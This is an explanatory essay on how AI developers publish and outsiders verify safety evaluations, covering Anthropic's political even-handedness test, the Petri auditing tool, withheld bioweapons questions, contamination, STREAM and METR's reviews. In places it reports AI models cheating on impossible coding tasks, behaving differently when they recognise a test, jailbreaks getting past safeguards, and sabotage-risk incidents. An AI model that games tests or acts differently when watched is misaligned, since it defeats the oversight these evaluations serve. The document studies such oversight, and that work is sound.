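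The graders also disagreed systematically. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as failures because one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or because one side got a much more persuasive argument. Claude's standard seems closer to what most people would mean by equal help, but a reader who saw only the percentages would not know that Llama 4's low score depended partly on the grader.

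Agreement between models from different companies does not rule out a shared bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested judge models from three companies on sample responses that were clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning or balanced. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they did not place the balanced response exactly in the centre, and they penalised the right-leaning one heavily. Claude was both a judge and a test subject, which the researchers acknowledged as a possible conflict of interest.

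A more direct check is to ask people with opposing views to rate the responses. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues. The default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. This result is compatible with a high even-handedness score, because Anthropic tests whether each side gets equally good help with its own request, while Stray's participants judged a single answer that people on both sides might read.

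Stray and colleagues describe the companies' neutrality tests, including Anthropic's, as proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. The researchers' stronger complaint is that the companies do not test their measures on people. Anthropic's 85% figure measures how often human graders agreed with one another, not whether conservatives and liberals would both consider the passing pairs fair. Stray's team published all 1,600 responses and people's ratings of them, so anyone who distrusts the analysis can redo it.

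### What outsiders found when they reran the test

Long Phan and others at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, ran Anthropic's pairs on newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's 2025 run. Grok may have changed, but the test conditions also changed. Phan's team used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so GPT-5.5 also graded its own answers.

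They then measured whether a model describes the two sides in different tones, which Anthropic's test covers less directly. For example, a model might attribute harm to a religion in one answer and only to its extremists in the other. On this measure, where 100% means no detectable difference, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%. Models that score about 90% for even-handedness can still do badly on a stricter definition of fairness. Phan and colleagues could compare the two measures on the same models because Anthropic had released its pairs.

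Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's pairs to study a training method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on politically slanted articles. With ordinary training, the model scored 49.8% for even-handedness. It scored 64.8% when each training example came with a label describing its slant and the researchers then asked the model to be unbiased. Harris and colleagues treat the improvement as directional evidence only, because one Claude model wrote the training articles and another graded the results.

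Their results also show how poorly scores carry over from one set-up to another. Before any extra training, the small Llama scored 82.0% when told to be unbiased. Llama 4 Maverick, a newer and much larger model, scored 16 points lower in Anthropic's test, which used different instructions and a different grader.

### Petri, a tool that writes its own tests

Petri, another open-source release from Anthropic, creates new conversations each time, whereas the even-handedness test is a fixed list of requests. The tester supplies a short instruction, called a seed, describing a situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and simulates any software that the tested model tries to operate. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with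 111 seeds, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181.

Anthropic had already released the attacks from Ganguli's red-teaming study in 2022, along with questions that language models had written to test for traits such as political opinions. These collections are a useful record of early methods, but developers have had years to train their models on them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. It later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Academic researchers have since examined the tool, with mixed results.

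The favourable evidence on Petri comes from *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Petri's score for concerning behaviour separated the two groups almost perfectly, and ten runs were enough for a stable result. The paper also notes that Petri's scores are more informative for comparing models than as absolute values.

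Slater and colleagues found that the scores depend heavily on how the user sets up Petri. They tested whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks, with cheating scored from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, the average score for one combination of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related test, the average for one combination rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the related test alone produced much of that increase, perhaps because it suggested ways to provoke cheating.

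The tested models were the same throughout, so someone could get a reassuring result by choosing the set-up. A Petri score means little unless the developer also publishes the seeds, the auditor and judge models, and everything it gave the auditor.

Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic hopes the tool's independence from any AI company will make its results more credible.

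### Blog posts, preprints and peer-reviewed papers

Developers publish tests and findings in several kinds of document, some of which are checked more than others. For a blog post, the company decides what checking to do. Anthropic introduced the even-handedness test in a blog post on 13 November 2025. Eleven days later, it corrected the share of answers in which Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, and noted the change at the bottom of the page.

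A preprint is a research paper that its authors put online without waiting for outside review. The hosting website may check that it is a genuine paper on a suitable subject, but does not vouch for the results. The studies by Phan and Slater both circulated as preprints. For a peer-reviewed paper, several independent researchers also assess the work and can demand changes or recommend rejection. But they seldom rerun the experiments, and the process can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

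System cards can look like scientific papers without meeting the same standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) complains that developers often present their tests in the style of a preprint while omitting basic details of method. Readers may do better to judge a report by the materials released with it than by its format. A blog post published with its prompts and grading instructions can be easier to check than a peer-reviewed paper without them.

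### Dangerous content: the 33 bioweapons questions

The best reason to withhold a test is that it could help someone cause harm. To test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, testers need questions about the difficult steps and an answer key. A reader with bad intentions could learn from both, and even the choice of questions might show which problems experts consider most important. How much this would help such a reader is hard to measure, and publishing the material to find out would be irresponsible.

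In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic included results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic described the test as covering specific steps toward a weapon. Reed and colleagues argue that readers could not interpret the result from this description, because it left unclear whether the questions asked for facts or plans, whether they were precise or open-ended, and whether a correct answer was a general summary or a detailed technical explanation.

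These differences affect what any score would mean. If the questions covered facts available in a library, a high score would be little cause for alarm and a low one would be reassuring. If the model had to work out why a procedure had failed, a high score would be much more worrying. Any score would also be imprecise because the test has so few questions. Each is worth three percentage points, and a score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points.

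Publishing one example with the dangerous details removed would answer several of these questions. An invented one might read: "A team follows [procedure] to produce [agent] but gets [result]. Explain the most likely cause and what the team should change first." This teaches readers nothing about weapons, but shows that the model has to diagnose a problem and reply in its own words. A similarly redacted answer, with its marking scheme, would show how much detail the grader expected.

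Reed and colleagues found no sample questions for the chemical and biological tests in Anthropic's card, OpenAI's card for o3, or Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's card does include samples from its less sensitive test of harmful requests, and OpenAI has published a redacted item elsewhere, so publishing sample questions is feasible.

A developer that releases a redacted example still chooses which question to show. It could pick an unusually hard one, which would make a low score look less reassuring than it should, or an unusually easy one. An outside reviewer could draw the question at random instead, but even then nobody could run the test from a single redacted item or check the other 32 for mistakes.

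### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web, and once someone posts a test there, other people copy it into articles, code collections and forum discussions. A model trained on the questions and answers may then score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, had accidentally entered the model's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the published results.

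Memorisation can skew results in either direction, depending on the test. A model that had memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge would look more dangerous than it is, and the developer might add safeguards it does not need. Memorised refusals would be worse, because they would make a model look safer than it is. The even-handedness test has no answer key to memorise, but its paired requests have been public since 2025, and a model could learn how to respond to those particular pairs.

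Fear of contamination is a fair reason to withhold part of a large private test, but not all of it, since one example out of 33 would do little damage if it leaked into training data.

One partial remedy is to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test. Developers can then exclude any document containing the string from their training data. BIG-bench carries such a marker, but part of the test got into GPT-4's training data anyway. The method fails if someone copies or translates the questions without the marker. It also relies on each developer to apply the filter, and outsiders can't see whether a developer has done so.

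Another remedy is to publish part of a test and keep an equivalent part private. If a model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely explanation. The private part becomes less reliable with use, because a developer that checks every new version against it will tend to select the versions that happen to do well. Testing another company's model also means sending the private questions to that company's computers, and readers have to trust whoever holds the questions.

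A public test with a clear structure is easier to renew. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 new pairs of political requests from Anthropic's categories and task types. They used the new pairs for training and kept Anthropic's original pairs for the final test, but an outsider could use the same approach to write a new test.

### Evaluation awareness and training to the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a scenario as artificial may act more cautiously than it would with a real user. Publishing the scenario could make this problem worse, because later models may be trained on text about it.

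There is good evidence that models recognise tests. In Anthropic's Petri experiments, some models' written reasoning included statements that they were being tested. The company rewrote its seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Among the Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which a model mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%, so much of the problem remained. The more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models missed them.

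Some clues that a model is being tested come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves oddly, and testers can remove those. Others are part of what the test measures. A test of whether a model will misuse secret information has to give it some, which is unusual. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, largely dealt with the first kind of clue in its own tests, but when it asked models directly, they could still reliably distinguish its tests of misbehaviour from harmless real use.

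This doesn't show that publication was to blame, because a secret test can be just as artificial as a public one. Open release has also helped to reduce the problem. Outside researchers made Petri's scenarios more realistic by giving the auditor real code, and Slater's team built on that work. Dish, a current add-on, runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model would have in actual use. Publishing a tool like Petri carries less risk than publishing a fixed set of scenarios, because the details change from run to run, though a model could still learn to recognise the general style.

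A developer can also train to the test without exposing the model to any test items. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on public tests of general ability to get a good score, and worry that the same could happen with safety tests.

Training can raise a model's score without cheating. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 political prompts quite different from Anthropic's. Its even-handedness score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, higher than that of any leading model they tested. Its score for consistent tone also rose, from 20.9% to 61.5%, so it seems to have learned something broader than how to pass Anthropic's test. If only its score on that public test had risen, the improvement would have been suspect.

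### Private conversations

Real conversations with chatbots are the most realistic test material, but developers have good reason not to publish them. Users discuss their health, families and work, and deleting their names may not conceal who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at the *New York Times* identified one woman from her searches.

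When developers keep conversations private, outsiders can't check the claims based on them. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI estimates from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses to requests for recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses. Readers can't calculate the actual figure without knowing how many of the sampled conversations were political.

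OpenAI could publish that number without exposing anyone. Developers can also write new requests that follow the patterns of real ones, as Anthropic did for its election test. Stray's team adapted 200 prompts from public Reddit posts. These methods produce realistic wording, but they can't show how often a problem occurs in private use.

### Commercial secrecy

Good tests are expensive, and a company may not want to give them to competitors. The full details might also reveal how it gets the best performance from a model, or the products it is preparing. Sometimes the developer does not own the test. Reed and colleagues credit the 33 bioweapons questions to the consultancy Deloitte, so Anthropic may not have been free to publish them even if they had been harmless.

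Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess, because a company protecting a trade secret looks much like one hiding a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for years. They argue that companies with a commercial interest in a safety claim should give others the means to check it, though they do not accuse AI developers of anything similar to Merck's conduct.

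Anthropic weakened the commercial case for secrecy by releasing its even-handedness test even though two competitors had scored higher than Claude on it. It said that a shared standard would benefit the whole industry. Commercial secrecy is also a poor excuse for omitting basic facts, such as the number of questions or who graded the answers, because these would be of little use to a competitor.

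### Showing the test to a few outsiders

A developer that can't publish a test can still show it to people it trusts. Several companies share details with government institutes, whose staff can examine hazardous questions and run their own tests before a model's release. This keeps dangerous content from the public and reduces the risk that models will be trained on the test questions. However, the public learns only what the institute is willing and able to publish, and an institute that depends on a company's voluntary cooperation may hesitate to criticise that company.

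McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who leave out sensitive details give them to an independent reviewer and include the reviewer's signed statement in the system card. METR's review of unpublished parts of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report served a similar purpose. A reviewer's statement is most useful if it covers what the reviewers saw, how long they had, who paid them and where they disagreed with the company.

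Readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers could have signed a statement on whether the 33 bioweapons questions measured planning or recall, but an expert who suspected that the questions were too easy still could not have examined them.

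## Checking what a published safety result supports

A reader can ask four questions about a published safety result. Did the developer describe the test fully? Could someone else repeat it? Does it measure the harm the developer is concerned about? Has anyone independent confirmed the result?

A safety result that passes one check may not pass others. Anyone can repeat Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, but researchers still disagree about whether it measures fairness. A developer could describe a virology quiz in full without showing that a high-scoring model would help anyone make a weapon. An outside reviewer can confirm a conclusion using evidence that the public never sees, as METR did when it studied Anthropic's research in late 2026.

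### STREAM, a checklist for descriptions

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) addresses the first question. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions related to chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover red teaming or experiments in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

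The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat: which ability and danger the test concerns, what scores would suggest or rule out that danger, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, how the testers wrote and checked the marking scheme, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were running, and the prompts, tools and settings.
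- Performance: the scores, their margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: the human experts or other comparison, including how the testers recruited and instructed any people.
- Interpretation: the developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

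No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and three only if a model does. Another three apply if the test has a human baseline, and two if it does not. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has to meet 23 criteria.

Each criterion lists minimum details and further details. A card partly satisfies the criterion if it gives all the minimum details, and fully satisfies it if it also gives all or most of the further details. A developer that leaves out a detail because it is dangerous to publish can still get credit if an outside body has seen the detail and vouches for it in the card.

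McCaslin and colleagues make clear that these grades apply to the description of a test, not the test itself. A developer could meet every criterion while reporting a badly designed test. Even with a complete description, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test, because it may use private questions or an unreleased version of the model.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then met to settle their differences, occasionally by a vote. They sent their grades to the companies for comment. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

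Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, including 8 that were fully met. No card met the other 7 even partly. These totals are generous because they use the best mark that any test in any card received for each criterion. OpenAI's description of a test on laboratory procedures met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but its description of a set of long-form biological risk questions met only 8 of 22. The best-described test in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

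None of the three cards included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission is serious for a reader who suspects that a company chose its conclusion first. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would have combined the results if the model had passed some and failed others. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results in advance, which they could revise as they learned more.

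These grades are now mainly of historical interest. Each of the three companies has since replaced the model its card described several times, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been improving. They chose three of the most detailed cards of the time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

### One virology test in two formats

The o3 card shows why an accurate description is not enough. In the virology test mentioned earlier, o1 and o3 tied at 59% when each question had one correct choice, but when they had to find every correct choice, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after the card came out.

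The harder format turns small differences in knowledge into larger differences in score. A model can answer a single-choice question by recognising the one correct statement or ruling out the others. In the harder format, it has to judge every statement correctly. As a simplified example, suppose that each question has five statements and that a model's judgements of them are independent. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get about 35% of the questions right (0.81⁵), while one that judges 85% correctly will get about 44% right (0.85⁵).

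Guessing also narrows the gaps between scores in the easier format. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among five choices for the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/5. Raising k from 35% to 44% would raise this score from 48% to about 55%, so guessing alone would shrink a nine-point improvement to about seven points but not eliminate it.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that a better model would score almost no higher. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, though possible if many of the remaining questions depended on distinctions that neither model could make. The two pairs of scores also differ in other ways. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and each organisation chose its own settings. The change of format probably hid an improvement, but the published figures are not enough to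 determine how much of the difference it explains.

On the harder version, o3's score was about a quarter higher than o1's. SecureBio's researchers reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on that version, so both models scored well above the experts. These scores don't show how much either model would help someone who wanted to produce a virus.

### Repeating a published result

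In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined reporting on a much larger scale, collecting about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests that many researchers use). The benchmarks cover many subjects, including mathematics and programming, so the figures do not describe safety tests specifically.

The researchers checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method came with the basic settings needed to repeat it. These include the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of combinations. When developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of the required details and the developers' reports included 0.0%.

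The 96.5% figure may overstate how much developers leave unpublished, because much of the data comes from a community project that converts results into a common format, and the conversion could omit a setting that was published in a long PDF. A test may also be repeatable in practice if the missing setting makes little difference. But anyone who wants to rerun a test has to find its settings somewhere, and in this collection they rarely accompany the score.

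Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can explain a gap, and people may be more likely to recheck a result that looks odd, so this does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong. But small differences between models, such as the 0.9-point gap between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on harmful coding requests, are hard to trust when only one organisation has measured them.

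Smaller models can have even less to check. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a short standard form and tried to fill it in for existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they entered no safety results and no outside risk assessment. For a version of OLMo 2, an American research model, they entered a safety score of 80.6 but put "N.A." in the space for the metric, so a reader would not know what the score measured.

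The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, computing power and use after release as well as testing. In the third edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in the second edition, from May 2024. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became less open.

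The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. A company can earn points by disclosing a poor result or lose them by keeping excellent tests private. The total score also doesn't show how well a company reports its safety tests, because a developer that publishes a lot about its training data could make up for saying little about dangerous capabilities.

### Whether the test measures the harm

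A score is more informative when readers can compare it with a baseline relevant to the danger. In the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared them with published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of the card could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

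Reed and colleagues point out that the added baseline favours the model on the virology test, because the human experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one. Even fair comparisons on all six tests would show only how well the model answers written questions, not how much it helps someone in a laboratory, where materials and manual skill also matter. Researchers can test that help directly by giving a task to two groups, one with the model and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, but this takes far more time and money than an automated quiz.

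Developers face a harder version of this problem when they assess whether AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

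Anthropic had separately said that its staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the non-profit group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic benefits as much from its AI tools as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

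Later figures show that such ratings can far exceed the speedup in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be roughly right, since research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. To find out whether research has accelerated, a developer would still do better to measure how fast its models are improving.

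### Tests by governments and rival companies

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the governments fund the work. In late 2024, under their earlier names, the two bodies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published reports on both. They warned that their time and resources had been limited. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude and got past the safeguards in most cases, so the reports included findings unwelcome to the developer.

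*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically give testers access under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. If an institute publishes nothing about a new model, readers can't tell whether it found no problems, ran no tests or was unable to release its findings.

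In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside check by testing each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings on 27 August. The companies exchanged access, so neither was the other's paying client.

OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but also their usefulness. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to go along with harmful requests in simulated scenarios. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason both to look for them and to exaggerate them. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which might have made those models look better or worse by comparison.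 The same tests would be more convincing if a neutral body repeated them.

### METR's changing access to Anthropic

METR has published more reviews of Anthropic's safety claims than most outsiders have. It relies on donations and states that it does not accept payment for assessing risk, though AI companies give it access to their models and free credit for using them.

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under restrictive terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details of the time and staffing for that assessment. A third arrangement, which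 Anthropic announced on 15 October, places a METR team inside the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

| | Review of misalignment section | Assessment of research acceleration | Team inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published or begun | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Access | The internal version of the August Risk Report only | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews and the private Risk Report | Office space, company hardware, and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
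| People and time | Three authors on a "relatively lightweight" review | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six staff |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part, but did neither | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence | Cannot block publication, and can redact only limited kinds of information |

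If a company can veto a review, the review is weaker evidence even when the company doesn't interfere with it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter their conclusions. But a company with a veto could block a harsh review while favourable ones still appeared, and readers might not know that anything was missing.

The newest arrangement removes most of this problem for METR, but not for every evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

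Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal powers and is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but any outside evaluator needs access that the company controls. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, and the public cannot easily check whether this has affected its judgement.

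### A confirmed conclusion with hidden evidence

METR's November assessment is strong on the fourth question and weak on the first two. METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic, examined data on unreleased models and reached their own conclusion. But readers cannot repeat most of the analysis, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

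That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its method. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Publishing the alternative estimates lets readers see how much the headline figure depends on METR's choices, even though they can't redo the calculation.

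In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Some of the disagreement was about one phrase in Anthropic's public Risk Report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic described AI as making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

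The public wording was accurate if the figure was 1.97, and Anthropic had some basis for caution because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would be unlikely to guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company considered a factor of 2 plausible. A checklist such as STREAM probably wouldn't reveal this kind of problem, but an outside reviewer with the private document could find it.

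Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the company under review decided which evidence was too useful to competitors to publish.

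METR reduced this problem by securing the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where they have to take its word. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points. Readers have good reason to want more of the evidence if experts who had seen it could not agree on what it meant.

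### Proposals for audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside assessment to work more like a financial audit. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, check a company's claims against evidence, and examine its internal decisions and security as well as its models. They would then publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on without seeing all the evidence.

The proposal includes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice. They recommend the second level, which requires greater access and a wider look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Nobody yet has the technical means to provide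 the top two levels.

Several of the recommendations address weaknesses in existing reviews. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed, because a safety finding can go out of date within days if the company alters the model's safeguards or system prompt.

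Paying for audits remains a problem. In most industries the audited company pays the auditor, who then has a reason to keep the client happy. METR avoids this by relying on donations, but donors may not want to pay for regular audits of some of the world's richest companies. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess, certify or insure AI systems, and might benefit if audits became standard.

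Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that auditors need standard claims to verify and settled methods for verifying them. Neither exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks companies should publish their evidence so that a wide range of researchers can argue about what it shows and develop standards from that debate.

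Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication isn't enough, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and takes expertise to interpret. Their argument is strongest for matters that experts already know how to check, such as whether a filter was switched on, but Cotra's is stronger for open questions, where one team's verdict may depend on assumptions that other experts would reject. METR's estimate of research acceleration addresses an open question, so the redactions are a bigger problem there than they would be in an audit of a company's filters.

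### From "very low" to "low"

Readers can also check a published judgement against later events. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company meant the models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would apply to later models within certain limits.

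METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had access to the unredacted version and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Neither the company's analysis nor outside review could replace experience of how the models would behave. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low.

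The incidents gave Anthropic enough reason to conclude that "very low" was no longer right, but they do not prove that the earlier estimate was unreasonable. An event correctly judged unlikely can still happen, and the estimate concerned catastrophes, which these incidents were not. Readers who had relied on the earlier wording were probably more confident than they should have been. They also have little way to judge how much the estimate changed, because "very low" and "low" are not numbers.

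The revision is relevant to a broader objection that system cards and risk reports serve as publicity. Companies usually publish a card on the day they launch a product, and they choose most of its tests and all of its wording. Even an alarming result can promote a model by making it look powerful. Companies have more incentive to promote their models when they are seeking investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. McCaslin and colleagues point out that tobacco companies used selective research for decades to promote their products as safe, and that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars.

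Critics have repeatedly used AI companies' own documents to find fault with the companies. Redwood could dispute the fourfold productivity claim because Anthropic had published it, and METR used the February Risk Report to argue that the staff survey proved little. The bad news in the August report also helped win over the blogger thezvi. Critics can check a published claim even if the company published it to impress customers.

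The objection is stronger when the claim is vague or the evidence is secret. Nobody can calculate whether Anthropic's alignment risk is "low". The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough to check, but METR needed the private report to show how close the company's own figures were to 2.

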